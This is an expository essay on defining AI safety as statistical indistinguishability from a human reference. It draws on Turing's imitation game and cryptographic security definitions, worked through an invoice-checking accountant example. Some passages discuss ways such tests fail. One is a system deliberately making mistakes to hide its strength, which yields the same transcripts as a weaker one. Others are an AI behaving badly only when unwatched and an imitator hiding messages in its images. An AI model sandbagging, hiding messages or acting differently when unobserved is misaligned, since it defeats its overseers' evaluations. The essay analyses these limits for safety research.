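# Indistinguishability from human behavior as a definition of safe AI

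## The imitation game in cryptography and in AI

Indistinguishability from human behavior is a proposed standard for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to use. The human reference is a person or group whose conduct in some job is acceptable, and the imitator is an AI system that does the same job. A distinguisher, which can be a human judge or a program, gets a transcript of one interaction and guesses whether the person or the AI produced it. The proposal is to accept the AI if no distinguisher with a realistic amount of computing power can guess noticeably better than chance, on the reasoning that whatever the AI did could just as well have come from the person.

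The idea combines a party game that Alan Turing described in 1950 with a style of definition that cryptographers worked out in the 1980s.

### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" because he saw no sensible way to define its terms. His substitute starts with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who questions them to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before. In most later accounts, the interrogator has to tell a person from a machine instead of a man from a woman.

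Turing's criterion compares the interrogator's error rate when a machine takes one player's place with the error rate when both players are human. The machine passes if the two rates are about the same, so it does not have to fool everybody. The answers are typewritten so that the interrogator judges only the text and not tone of voice.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, machines would play the game so well that a typical interrogator with five minutes to ask questions would be right at most 70 percent of the time. Recent language models have reached this mark in some experiments. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out, the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges are all adjustable. Turing fixed them only for the forecast, not for the test itself. Unlike cryptographers, he had no theorem to prove, so a loose "as often" was good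 enough.

### What "cannot tell apart" means to a cryptographer

Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, sought a definition of secure encryption. Public-key schemes at the time relied on functions that anyone could compute but only the holder of a secret could reverse. Goldwasser and Micali objected that a function can be hard to reverse and still leak part of its input. For example, encryption that hides each card but reveals its suit would ruin a game of poker played over the telephone.

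Goldwasser and Micali defined security by a test that uses two algorithms. The message finder looks for two messages whose encryptions are easy to tell apart. The line tapper receives an encryption of one of them and outputs a 0 or a 1. A scheme is secure if no efficient message finder can find a pair for which an efficient line tapper's output differs noticeably depending on which message was encrypted. They note that such a pair may exist, so long as finding it is infeasible. This definition requires encryption to be random, because if a message always produced the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper could encrypt both candidates with the public key and compare. Their scheme therefore uses coin tosses, which give every message many possible encryptions. They then proved that if a scheme is secure in this sense, an efficient eavesdropper can compute nothing about a message from its ciphertext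 that the eavesdropper could not have computed without it.

This way of thinking compares distributions. A distribution assigns a probability to each possible output. A coin-tossing encryption procedure has one distribution over ciphertexts for every message, and a person answering a question has a distribution over answers, since on another day the same person would word the reply differently. A distinguisher takes a sample from one of two distributions and gives a one-bit verdict. Its distinguishing advantage is the gap between how often it gives a certain verdict in the two cases:

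advantage = | Pr[verdict "AI" when shown the AI] − Pr[verdict "AI" when shown the human] |

Suppose a judge answers "AI" for 60 percent of the AI's transcripts and 50 percent of the person's. Her advantage is |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.10. If a fair coin decides which kind of transcript she gets, she is right 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 55 percent of the time, not 60, because she also mislabels half of the person's transcripts. A judge who answers "AI" 60 percent of the time regardless of the transcript correctly labels just as many of the AI's transcripts but has an advantage of 0.

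In cryptography, an algorithm is *efficient* if the number of computing steps it takes stays below some polynomial in the security parameter n, which in practice is something like the length of the key. The honest users' algorithms must run within one fixed polynomial, while the attacker's may use any polynomial. MIT's *Foundations of Cryptography Lecture 2* gives n² for the users and n¹⁰⁰ or more for the eavesdropper. Applied to AI, this convention would let the observer use far more computation than the system under examination.

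An advantage is *negligible* if, for every polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not. Requiring an advantage of exactly zero would be too strict, because an eavesdropper can always guess the key at random and will occasionally be right. For a 128-bit key, the probability of a correct guess is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

Cryptographers draw the line at polynomials because attempts can be repeated. Goldreich (1987), in *Randomness, Interactive Proofs and Zero-Knowledge*, explains that an event of negligible probability remains unlikely after any polynomial number of tries, while one of non-negligible probability becomes almost certain. The judge above illustrates the second case. If she sees 100 independent transcripts from a single source and concludes "AI" when she would have said so for at least 55 of them, her advantage rises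 from 0.10 to about 0.68. An advantage of 2⁻¹²⁸ would still be tiny after a billion transcripts, because a proof technique called the hybrid argument shows that the total can grow no faster than the number of samples.

The same test also gave cryptographers a definition of randomness. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. For decades people had checked such programs with batteries of statistical tests, but *On the Impact of Cryptography on Complexity Theory* (Goldreich, 2019) observes that an ad hoc battery is of little use in cryptography, because an attacker can try something outside it. Manuel Blum and Micali proposed that no efficient algorithm should be able to predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. Meanwhile, Yao was building a general theory of the information that a feasible computation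 can extract, in *Theory and application of trapdoor functions* (1982). Goldreich credits him with seeing that unpredictability is equivalent to computational indistinguishability from true randomness, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the generator's output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. However, *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* (Reyzin) reports that the theorem does not appear in the 1982 paper and that Yao found the proof later and never published it.

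The definition is useful because any efficient program that uses random bits can be given pseudorandom ones instead without harm. If the program behaved differently, running it and watching the result would be an efficient way to tell the two sources apart, and by assumption there is none. This holds for every efficient use, including uses that nobody had in mind when designing the generator.

The two sources are still very different. A generator that stretches 128 bits into a million can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and an observer with unlimited time could try every seed and recognize its output almost without error. Goldreich concludes that an object is pseudorandom only relative to an observer.

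In a 1987 survey for a volume marking fifty years of the universal Turing machine, Goldreich called this approach "behaviouristic" because it ignores internal differences between two machines and considers only their effect on an observer with limited resources. Wigderson explicitly connects the approach to Turing's test in *Imitation Games*, a lecture for a general audience. He writes Turing's test, secure encryption, secure protocols and pseudorandomness in the same form, p₀ ≈ p₁, where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that a referee gives a certain verdict in two different worlds. The cases differ in what the referee compares and in who may serve as referee, which is any human in Turing's test and any efficient algorithm in the others.

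### Real and ideal worlds

Encryption and randomness are simple cases, with a single string to look at. When several people exchange messages and some of them may cheat, it is harder even to list what could go wrong. Cryptographers therefore use simulation-style definitions, which compare the real system with an imaginary one in which nothing can go wrong, or only known things can.

The standard example comes from Yao's *Protocols for Secure Computations*, another 1982 paper. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. Alice has i million and Bob has j million, where i and j are whole numbers from one to ten.

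In the ideal world there is a third party that nobody can corrupt. Alice and Bob each tell it their number in private, and it tells both of them whether i is smaller than j and nothing more. Cryptographers call such an exactly specified helper an ideal functionality. Here the whole specification is to output 1 if i < j and 0 otherwise.

In the real world there is no such helper, and the parties can only exchange messages. In Yao's protocol, Alice has a public encryption function on N-bit numbers that only she can reverse.

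1. Bob picks a random number x, encrypts it with Alice's function, subtracts j − 1 from the result and sends her that.
2. Alice decrypts the number she received and the nine numbers after it. One of the ten results, the one in position j, is Bob's x, but she cannot tell which.
3. She reduces all ten modulo a random prime, adds 1 to every result after position i, and sends Bob the prime and the list.
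4. Bob looks at position j. If the entry still matches x modulo the prime, Alice has at least as much as he does; if it is off by one, she has less. He tells her the answer.

To show that Alice learns only the answer, one writes a simulator. This program is given only what Alice has in the ideal world, her own i and the one-bit answer, and must forge a record of everything she would receive in the real protocol. In that protocol, she receives a single number from Bob and later the answer. Bob produces his number by encrypting a random value and subtracting at most nine from the result. Because encryption only shuffles the N-bit numbers, Bob's number is almost exactly a random N-bit number whatever j is. The simulator therefore picks a random N-bit number and writes the answer after it. No distinguisher, however powerful, can tell the forgery from the real record with an advantage above 9/2ᴺ.

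If Alice could have forged the conversation herself from her own number and the answer, then taking part in it taught her nothing beyond the answer.

Keeping Alice's information private from Bob depends on a limit on his computing power. Bob receives ten numbers and can check only one. Yao notes that Bob could still guess what a neighboring entry decrypts to, encrypt the guess with Alice's public function, and learn something extra if he was right. The protocol counts as private only because Bob cannot make enough guesses in a reasonable time.

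*How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) describes the ideal world as "secure by definition", but in its version for parties who break the rules, a dishonest Alice can still cheat in two ways. She can report a false fortune to the trusted party, and she can take her answer and make the trusted party stop before Bob gets his. Lindell deliberately allows the second abuse because, in general, no two-party protocol can prevent it. A real protocol that is indistinguishable from this ideal has the same two weaknesses, so its security proof doesn't protect Bob if Alice lies about her wealth.

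Lindell gives a theorem for protocols that run one after another inside a larger system. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2013) sets a more demanding standard, under which the observer may interact with the protocol while it runs alongside any others. A protocol that meets this standard stays secure in every context, so a designer can analyze a large system as though it contained the ideal functionality and then substitute the real protocol.

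### When the ideal is a person

The millionaires' ideal world is completely specified, so a skeptic can check that it is safe by going through all hundred possible pairs of fortunes and confirming that the trusted party never reveals more than it should. True randomness is also completely specified, since every n-bit string has probability 2⁻ⁿ. People first read the specification and decide that the ideal is acceptable, and indistinguishability then extends that judgment to the real system.

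One can collect transcripts of what a particular lawyer or programmer did, but no specification states what she would do in every case. The distinguishing advantage still makes sense, because she produces each possible transcript with some probability, and the arithmetic of the 0.10 example is unchanged.

Cryptographic proofs of indistinguishability do not carry over to AI. Goldwasser and Micali showed that anyone who could tell their ciphertexts apart would have an efficient method for deciding quadratic residuosity, a problem in number theory that they had good reason to think was hard. Such a proof starts from a formula for both distributions, and there is no formula for a person's behavior. The evidence that an AI is indistinguishable from a person has to come from observers who tried to tell them apart and failed. Pseudorandom generators were in roughly the same position when the only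 evidence for them was that they had passed a list of statistical tests.

People also do harm, for example by lying or by cutting corners when they are tired. In the millionaires' case the ideal had two faults, which Lindell could state in advance, but a person's faults are mostly unlisted, and the imitator reproduces them. If a conscientious accountant lets through one fraudulent invoice in every thousand she processes, so does a perfect imitation of her, against which every distinguisher has zero advantage. Over a million invoices, the imitation would let through about a thousand frauds.

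## Stating the definition: which human, which observer, what tolerance

Nobody can check whether an AI is indistinguishable from a person without first settling which person, in what circumstances, for which observer, and how closely. Written out, an imitator A is ε-indistinguishable from a human reference H if every distinguisher D in a class 𝒟 satisfies

| Pr[D(T(A, s)) = "AI"] − Pr[D(T(H, s)) = "AI"] | ≤ ε

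Here s is a situation drawn at random from a set S. T(A, s) is the transcript of A handling s, and T(H, s) is the transcript of the person handling it. D reads one transcript and returns a verdict. The left-hand side is the distinguishing advantage, and its probabilities account for the random choice of s and any randomness in how A, H and D behave.

A is the system under examination. Someone must choose H, S, T, 𝒟 and ε before the formula is true or false of A. To see how much each choice matters, suppose a firm wants an AI to replace an accountant who checks invoices.

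### The human reference

The human H could be this accountant, her department, or accountants in general. Suppose the firm picks the department, and one clerk in a hundred pads every invoice she handles. A system that matches the department invoice by invoice will pad one invoice in a hundred. The firm could find the clerk and dismiss her, but the system's padding is spread randomly across all its work.

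The broader the group of humans used as the reference, the less clear it is what the AI should match. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of AI-text detectors, points out that human prose has no canonical distribution, since a mathematician proving a lemma and a schoolchild sitting an exam are not samples from one stable source. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labeled 61.3 percent of these human-written essays as AI. Several early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and people who write in a second language often choose predictable words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6 percent. The detectors were tuned to a different group of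 human writers, so machine editing made the essays look more human. Another team reported that detectors built specifically for Graduate Record Examination essays separated human from AI writing almost perfectly on those essays, with no sign of a penalty for non-native writers.

*Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) argues that Turing's reference was the average person, mistakes included. A firm that cares about safety would rather copy its most careful accountant. Kabbach also observes that people taking part in the Turing test compete to seem normal, so they behave as they think a normal person should. The firm therefore needs reference transcripts of the accountant doing her ordinary work, rather than trying to seem normal in a test.

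### The same situation for a person and a machine

Suppose the AI matches the accountant exactly except on invoices from one supplier, which make up one in a thousand. She always rejects these and the AI always approves them. If situations come up at random, the best distinguisher has an advantage of 0.001, which most tolerances would allow. If the definition requires the bound to hold in each situation separately, the AI fails, because the advantage on that supplier's invoices is 1. An average over S is adequate when nobody chooses the situations, but the supplier can choose to send more invoices.

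It is also unclear what it means to put a person in an AI's situation, since the AI may receive a data file where the person would have a sheet of paper and a telephone. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano addresses this in *Against mimicry*, an early blog post about a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. He imagines the user operating the AI by remote control. She still acts in her own interest, but her output has exactly the same format as the AI's. She will also have inputs that the AI lacks, so Christiano has the AI predict her behavior from the sensor readings it does have.

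Under this reading, an AI can count as indistinguishable from a human even if it acts at the wrong times. Suppose a worker drives a warehouse forklift by remote control and sees the floor through both a window and the truck's camera. On one trip in fifty, somebody steps into the camera's blind spot and she brakes. Nothing in the camera images distinguishes those trips, so an AI that reproduces her behavior given the images will brake on a random 2 percent of trips. An observer who gets only the images and the driving commands can't tell the two apart, while an observer at the window soon could. The warehouse could cover the window while it collects her transcripts, but then the reference would be a person who can't see into the blind spot either.

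Anthropic already uses a looser form of this comparison. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, it asks Claude to read a business's unexplained instructions as a new employee would. A new customer service employee told by an airline not to discuss current weather conditions, for example, would probably assume that the airline wants to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about delays, and would tell customers that she can't discuss the subject. Because this employee is imaginary, an observer has no transcripts of hers to compare with Claude's, so the comparison guides Claude's judgment but doesn't define a test.

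### What the transcript contains

If the transcript lists only which invoices were approved, an observer has a distinguishing advantage of zero between the accountant and an AI that copies all the accountant's decisions but also emails the firm's supplier list to a stranger. If the transcript also logs outgoing email, the advantage is 1.

More detail can also make a transcript less useful. If she spends four minutes on an invoice and the AI spends a fraction of a second, timestamps immediately identify the AI, but the firm learns nothing about whether the AI is safe. Turing had the answers typed for a similar reason. Whoever designs the transcript has to decide in advance which differences could matter for harm, because the formula doesn't specify them.

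A transcript can also be a finished document or a conversation. An essay detector gets a fixed text, whereas Turing's interrogator could choose each question based on the last answer. The transcript of a conversation depends on D as well as A, because it includes D's questions. Schnell describes any change in the observation as a change of experiment. Extra evidence never makes the best possible classifier worse, but it may not make it better. An AI that passes on single emails may therefore fail on a month of correspondence, or under questioning.

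### The class of distinguishers

Suppose first that 𝒟 contains every possible distinguisher, with no limit on computation. For a certain kind of invoice, the accountant and the AI behave as follows:

| | Approve | Query | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| AI | 85% | 10% | 5% |

The best rule is to return "AI" for each outcome that is more likely under the AI, which here means a query or a rejection. That happens 15 percent of the time with the AI and 10 percent with her, so the advantage is 0.05. This equals half the sum of the absolute differences in the three columns (5, 2 and 3 points), which statisticians call the total variation distance, or TV. As Schnell sets out, if the two sources are equally likely beforehand, the smallest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), here 47.5 percent. Perfect detection requires a TV of 1, meaning that no transcript could have come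 from both.

Nobody can fill in such a table for real behavior. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) define imitation between any two agents that exchange messages. One version of their definition requires closeness in total variation over every possible distribution of contexts. They concede that there is no good way to test this, because the number of contexts is unlimited. Their main definition instead uses a single judge. Agent A passes against agent B if B, questioning an unknown partner, cannot reliably tell whether the partner is another copy of B or A instructed to imitate B. They find this natural because people were both the target and the judges in Turing's game. In another variant, the judge can be any third agent.

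Whether an AI passes as human depends on who is judging. An AI whose notes on invoices use the word "accordingly" twice as often as the accountant's might fool all her colleagues and still fail against a program that counts words. A colleague could instead test it by asking what the two of them had for lunch last Friday. Mitropolsky and colleagues use a similar trick in a proof. They construct an agent B whose copies all know a password, and B, as judge, asks for it. An imitator that has never met B fails however capable it is, but one that could question a copy of B beforehand passes perfectly. So the definition has to specify what the judge knows, what the imitator has had a chance to learn, and how much either can compute.

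The cryptographic convention for limiting computation does not carry over, because an accountant has no key length that could grow. A definition for AI has to name an actual quantity, such as a number of operations or an hour of questioning. Mitropolsky and colleagues have the same problem and measure size by the amount of communication instead. In one variant, the imitator gets at most n rounds of conversation with a specimen of its target, and the judge's advantage over guessing must become negligible as n grows.

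### The tolerance

With ε = 0.01, an AI satisfies the formula if it behaves exactly like the accountant on 99 invoices out of 100 and sends the payment to a stranger on the hundredth. The accountant never does this, so a distinguisher that checks for it has an advantage of exactly 0.01.

Authors measure tolerance on different scales. Mitropolsky and colleagues define the advantage as the judge's probability of being right minus one half, which is half the advantage in the formula above. Turing's 70 percent forecast corresponds to an advantage of 0.2 on their scale and 0.4 on the one used here, which is very large by the standards of cryptography.

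The tolerance must also be large enough to check. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, defines intelligence with a formula of the same form, under which a system is ε-intelligent about a concept if no distinguisher in a chosen family can separate its examples from the given ones by more than ε. Ng adds that the distinguishers' own margin of error must be smaller than ε, so judges whose assessments are off by five percentage points can't certify a tolerance of one percentage point.

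Sampling error also limits how small a tolerance can be tested. If a distinguisher returns "AI" about half the time, measuring its advantage to within 0.01 takes roughly 20,000 transcripts each from the AI and the human. At four minutes an invoice, the accountant would need about eight months of full-time work to produce her share, and the result would cover only that one distinguisher.

### Three versions from the AI safety literature

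Christiano's copycat is the simplest version and has no observer. The human, H, is the user, and the AI does whatever it predicts she would do. This is appealing because such a system "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out most catastrophes, unless the user would cause them herself.

An AI that predicts a person's actions as accurately as it can may still be distinguishable from that person. Suppose the accountant queries three in ten borderline invoices for reasons that the AI cannot detect. If the copycat always takes her most likely action, it approves all ten, and a distinguisher that returns "AI" on every approval has an advantage of 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. To satisfy the formula, the copycat would have to query three in ten at random. Christiano rejects the copycat for a different reason, arguing that machines can't match people exactly in any rich domain and that the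 nearest match may copy only a person's failures.

Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, included the observer again in her reply to *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a post that raises the concern that a system trained to copy human decisions will learn its own planning process, slightly different from the human one. Taylor suggested that a safety argument for imitation would need something like the property that the imitator is "indistinguishable from the actual human on this distribution", for distinguishers from a given model class with given information. She leaves S, 𝒟 and the distinguishers' information unspecified, and she doesn't mention a tolerance.

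She also asked whether the distinguisher sees the imitator's internal states. A distinguisher that doesn't see them cannot tell whether the imitator's random choices come from a pseudorandom generator or from an outside source of randomness. Anyone who can read the generator's seed can predict every choice.

But internal states can't simply go into the transcript. A person has no memory file to print out, so including one would immediately identify the machine. Anyone who wants the observer to see the AI's internal states has to decide what human data to compare them with. The original post's author replied that indistinguishability for an idealized observer might be worth studying, but was not something to expect on a deadline.

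*Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, an essay by Roko on the forum LessWrong, gives a more specific definition than Taylor does. Its "strong form" of the Turing test is the claim that for every human H there exists a machine m(H) that no detector can statistically tell from H by the information the two put out. The detector can be any combination of people and machines that uses at most 10³⁰ floating-point operations in total. A copy of the essay on another forum sets the limit at 10³⁵, and both texts describe their number as "very large, but not astronomical". The comparison covers about a year of life and is between many copies of H, who start out sleepy, slightly tipsy, surprised or distracted, and many copies of m(H) in similar conditions. Nobody could carry it out, because a person lives each year only once. Roko also does not say how large a statistical difference would count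 as telling the two apart.

The words "there exists a machine" make this a claim about what is possible, whereas the formula at the start of this section is true or false of a particular A. Roko's claim could be true while every AI that anyone has built fails, just as a proof that secure ciphers exist would not show that the cipher on a given phone is secure. The essay uses the claim to argue that safe superintelligence is possible, in an argument that replaces people with machines one at a time. It explicitly leaves building and validating the copies to "some different and more practical path".

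The case for the claim is that the brain computes some function, and the same function on other hardware would pass any test. One commenter put the chance of an AI meeting the standard below 1 percent, because so many detectors can run within 10³⁰ operations. Another compared the strong form to a trustworthiness test for bank tellers. If a teller passes, gets the job and then steals money, it doesn't help to say he has now failed the test, because a test has to happen before it matters. Roko answered that the strong form is a mathematical criterion, like a building's center of mass, which an AI either meets or doesn't, and not a test that anyone carries out. On that reading, an AI that misbehaves only when nobody is watching fails, since the criterion covers unwatched conduct too, but an evaluator who has seen only its watched conduct can't tell that it fails.

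### When the AI is better than the person

Under this definition, any reliable difference from human behavior counts against the AI, even if the AI does better. In 1950, Turing discussed the possibility that an interrogator could set the human and the machine arithmetic problems, and the machine "would be unmasked because of its deadly accuracy". His solution was for the machine to make deliberate mistakes calculated to confuse the interrogator.

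Skill at advanced mathematics, as well as at arithmetic, can now reveal that a system is not human. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems, and the hardest take a specialist several days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tier 4 consists of 43 problems that Epoch AI considers exceptionally difficult, two of them public. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, which works out to 40 of the 41 private problems.

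A distinguisher for this system needs only the problems and an answer key, and it can return "AI" whenever more than 30 answers are right. It is efficient, because a computer can run each submitted answer in 30 seconds or less. Hardly any mathematician could get 30 right across so many branches of the subject, so the distinguisher's advantage is close to 1, and it would be the same if GPT-6 Astra had never done anything harmful.

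Unusual efficiency can also distinguish a system from a human. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of the levels in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark's game-like environments. A typical player would beat the median on about half of the levels, so a distinguisher could tell the two apart by counting actions.

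Turing's solution, having the machine make deliberate mistakes, was reasonable for a parlor game but is poor for a useful machine. Kabbach asks who needs machines that make mistakes. Deliberate mistakes also create a safety problem, because a system that holds back produces the same transcripts as one that can do no better. The commenter who brought up the bank teller made the same objection to Roko, that a Turing test doesn't distinguish a system its makers have successfully limited from one that is hiding its strength.

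Christiano responds to the ceiling by letting H be a person with AI help. In his example, one AI performs a robot's basic motions, a person uses it to carry out a complex task, and a second AI learns to imitate the two of them together. The second AI could then help a person produce the examples for a third.

The drawback is that H is no longer someone whose conduct people already know to be acceptable. The firm trusts its accountant because of her record, but it has no record of her working with a program that reads ten thousand invoices an hour, and she can't check most of what the program does. Errors also build up from one stage to the next. Even under the strictest version of imitation in Mitropolsky and colleagues, where closeness must hold for every possible observer, the tolerances add. If A is within ε₁ of B, and B is within ε₂ of C, the proof shows only that A is within ε₁ + ε₂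 of C.

The more the helper contributes, the less the result depends on the person's good character. A mathematician with access to GPT-6 Astra could score about 97 percent on Tier 4 by passing on its answers. An AI indistinguishable from that mathematician would not be subject to the ceiling, but the reference would effectively be GPT-6 Astra, and someone would still have to show by other means that GPT-6 Astra was safe.

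## What the definition guarantees and how the guarantee weakens

Suppose the firm has chosen a human reference, a set of situations, a transcript format, a class of distinguishers and a tolerance ε, and has an AI that satisfies the formula. The firm can then bound the rates of events that nobody tested for. If the accountant pays the same invoice twice in 0.3 percent of her sessions and ε is 0.001, the AI does so in 0.2 to 0.4 percent of its sessions.

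### The transfer bound

Let E be any event that a program in the class 𝒟 can recognize from the transcript. Then

| Pr[E happens with A] − Pr[E happens with H] | ≤ ε

The proof turns the program that recognizes E into a distinguisher that returns "AI" whenever E has happened. The probability that it returns "AI" is then the probability of E, so the left-hand side is its advantage, and the definition limits the advantage of every distinguisher in 𝒟 to ε. If the AI paid twice in 0.5 percent of its sessions, a program that checks for double payments would have an advantage of 0.002, and the AI would not have satisfied the definition.

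The guarantee also limits differences in average amounts. If no overpayment can exceed $10,000, a distinguisher can compute the overpayment in a session, divide it by $10,000 and return "AI" with that probability. Its advantage is the difference between the AI's and the human's average overpayments, divided by $10,000, so at ε = 0.001 the averages differ by at most $10.

The bound depends on two conditions:

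- A distinguisher in 𝒟 must be able to work out, within its limit on computation, whether the event happened.
- Everything it needs for this must be in the transcript.

The limit on computation is less restrictive than it sounds, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a long logical formula, where finding values for the variables that make it true may be infeasible but checking proposed values is quick. The bound therefore covers wrong answers to problems that no program in 𝒟 could solve, as long as some program in 𝒟 can check the answers.

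A weak class of distinguishers gives a weak guarantee. Taylor et al. (2016) point out that an imitator trained against a judge that understands grammar but not content will learn to be grammatical but not correct. Likewise, if 𝒟 contains only grammar checkers, the firm learns from the transfer bound that the AI makes about as many grammatical mistakes as the accountant, but nothing about its sums. Even a strong class misses some harms, because no efficient test detects them. For example, *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, mentions an imitator that hides messages in its pictures of cats.

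The remote-controlled forklift shows that an AI can be dangerous even when an observer can't tell it from a human, if the transcript leaves something out. An observer who gets only the camera images and driving commands has an advantage of zero. But the human driver brakes for everyone who steps into the camera's blind spot, while the AI brakes at random and hits someone on 98 percent of the trips when a person steps there. These collisions happen on about 2 percent of all trips, so adding collision sensor readings to the transcript would raise the advantage from 0 to about 0.02.

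### The observer as the environment

Letting the observer run the warehouse avoids this problem. The observer then decides who walks where, produces the camera images, receives the driving commands, moves the truck accordingly and computes whether it hits anyone. The one-step proof therefore applies to collisions. If the AI is ε-indistinguishable for such an observer, then in that warehouse, collisions, spoiled goods and late deliveries happen about as often with the AI as with the driver.

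The observer has to be able to react while the work is going on. In Canetti's framework for cryptographic protocols, the observer is an "environment" that stands for everything outside the protocol, including other protocols and human users. At the end it outputs a guess about whether it has been dealing with the real protocol or the ideal one. In an earlier definition, as Canetti restates it, the environment could only supply the inputs at the start and collect the outputs at the end. Some natural protocols meet that definition but become insecure when just two copies run at once under a coordinated attack. Canetti therefore lets the environment exchange information with the attacker after every message.

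A supplier could do something similar to the firm by opening conversations with two copies of the AI and passing one copy's questions to the other as the supplier's own. An observer that reads one finished conversation at a time never does this, so the bound for that observer does not cover the supplier's trick.

Because the observer can play the environment, security also carries over when designers build large systems out of small ones. Suppose the firm has good evidence that, with the accountant at her desk, a major fraud gets past the auditors in at most 1 percent of years. It then replaces her with the AI and changes nothing else. If the figure rose to 5 percent, a distinguisher could tell the AI from the accountant with an advantage of at least 0.04 by putting the unknown candidate at the desk, running the firm for a year, and returning "AI" if a major fraud got through. This distinguisher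 consists of the clerks, the bank and the auditors together. If the AI is 0.001-indistinguishable for distinguishers of that size, the figure is at most 1.1 percent.

Canetti's composition theorem, which lets a designer replace an ideal protocol with a real one inside any larger system, rests on this argument. The proof converts any environment that can tell the two versions of the larger system apart into one that can tell the two versions of the component apart. The new environment runs the rest of the larger system inside itself and passes messages to and from the component.

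Canetti notes that the proof depends on one machine being able to simulate the whole system efficiently. This is no problem when every part of the system is a program, but the firm consists of people, and its results depend on customers, courts and the weather. There are two ways to deal with this, and both have drawbacks.

One option is to let the real world serve as the distinguisher. *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* does this with a detector made up of everyone AI has not yet replaced "and the rest of the world". This detector may exceed the essay's limit of 10³⁰ operations. If simulating one brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, simulating eight billion people for the year-long comparison takes about 2.5 × 10³², some 250 times the limit. The copy of the essay that sets the limit at 10³⁵ would allow enough operations to simulate the people, though perhaps not the rest of the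 world.

The other way is to shrink the environment. Roko concedes that a detector that simulates the entire world is overkill, and suggests that a local interface around each person would work roughly as well, though the proof would be less clean. But a detector at that interface would measure only local results. If the accountant's approvals affect whether a supplier in another country goes bankrupt, and the interface ends at her desk, the bound doesn't cover the bankruptcy, just as it didn't cover the collisions missing from the forklift's transcript.

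### Adding up over many conversations

So far the bound concerns one transcript. If the firm uses the AI N times, an observer who sees all N transcripts may have a larger advantage, and the hybrid argument limits how much larger. Take N = 3, and write H for a conversation with the person and A for a conversation with the AI. One can get from three human conversations to three AI conversations by changing one at a time:

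HHH → AHH → AAH → AAA

The two mixtures in the middle are called hybrids. They serve only as intermediate steps in the proof, so nobody needs to run them.

1. Let D be any distinguisher that reads three conversations, and let p₀, p₁, p₂ and p₃ be its probabilities of returning "AI" on the four sequences.
2. D's advantage between HHH and AAA is |p₀ − p₃|. This is at most |p₀ − p₁| + |p₁ − p₂| + |p₂ − p₃|, because a detour is never shorter than the direct route.
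3. Each term compares two sequences that differ in a single conversation. To deal with |p₁ − p₂|, take one conversation of unknown origin, put an AI conversation before it and a human conversation after it, and show all three to D. D is looking at AAH if the unknown conversation came from the AI and at AHH if it came from the person.
4. This procedure is a distinguisher for one conversation, and its advantage is |p₁ − p₂|. The definition limits it to ε.
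5. The other two terms are at most ε for the same reason, so D's advantage is at most 3ε.

For N conversations there are N changes, and the bound is Nε. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.001 for a thousand conversations and 0.1 for a hundred thousand. At a million or more, it is at least 1 and no longer excludes anything, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

Nε is only an upper limit on the advantage. Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan (2024), in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration*, cite a tighter limit of 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, which also holds for efficient observers, apart from a small correction. This does not help the firm much, because at ε = 10⁻⁶ the tighter limit is 63 percent for a million conversations and practically 100 percent for a billion.

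How fast the advantage really grows depends on the kind of difference. Compare two AIs, both with ε = 10⁻⁶:

- One approves borderline invoices with probability 0.500001, where the accountant approves exactly half.
- The other matches her perfectly, except that one time in a million it sends the payment to a stranger, which she never does.

Marcussen and colleagues use the example of a biased coin, which is like the approvals AI. They show that an observer needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to notice the bias, which is about 10¹² here. After a billion invoices, even the best observer has an advantage of only about 0.025. For the payments AI, about 1/ε samples are enough to notice the deviation from human behavior, and after a billion invoices it will have sent around a thousand payments to strangers.

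Statisticians capture the difference with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the squared distance, which is about ε²/2 for the approvals AI and ε/2 for the payments AI. Marcussen and colleagues prove a counterpart of this rule for observers with limited computation. Because ε is the same for both AIs, a firm that knows only ε has to allow for the possibility that its AI is like the payments AI.

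The transfer bound still holds for each conversation, so over N conversations the expected number in which a bad event happens is at most Nε higher for the AI than for the person, or 1,000 in a billion. A firm can budget for a thousand extra refunds, but the guarantee is useless against an event that would ruin the firm if it happened once.

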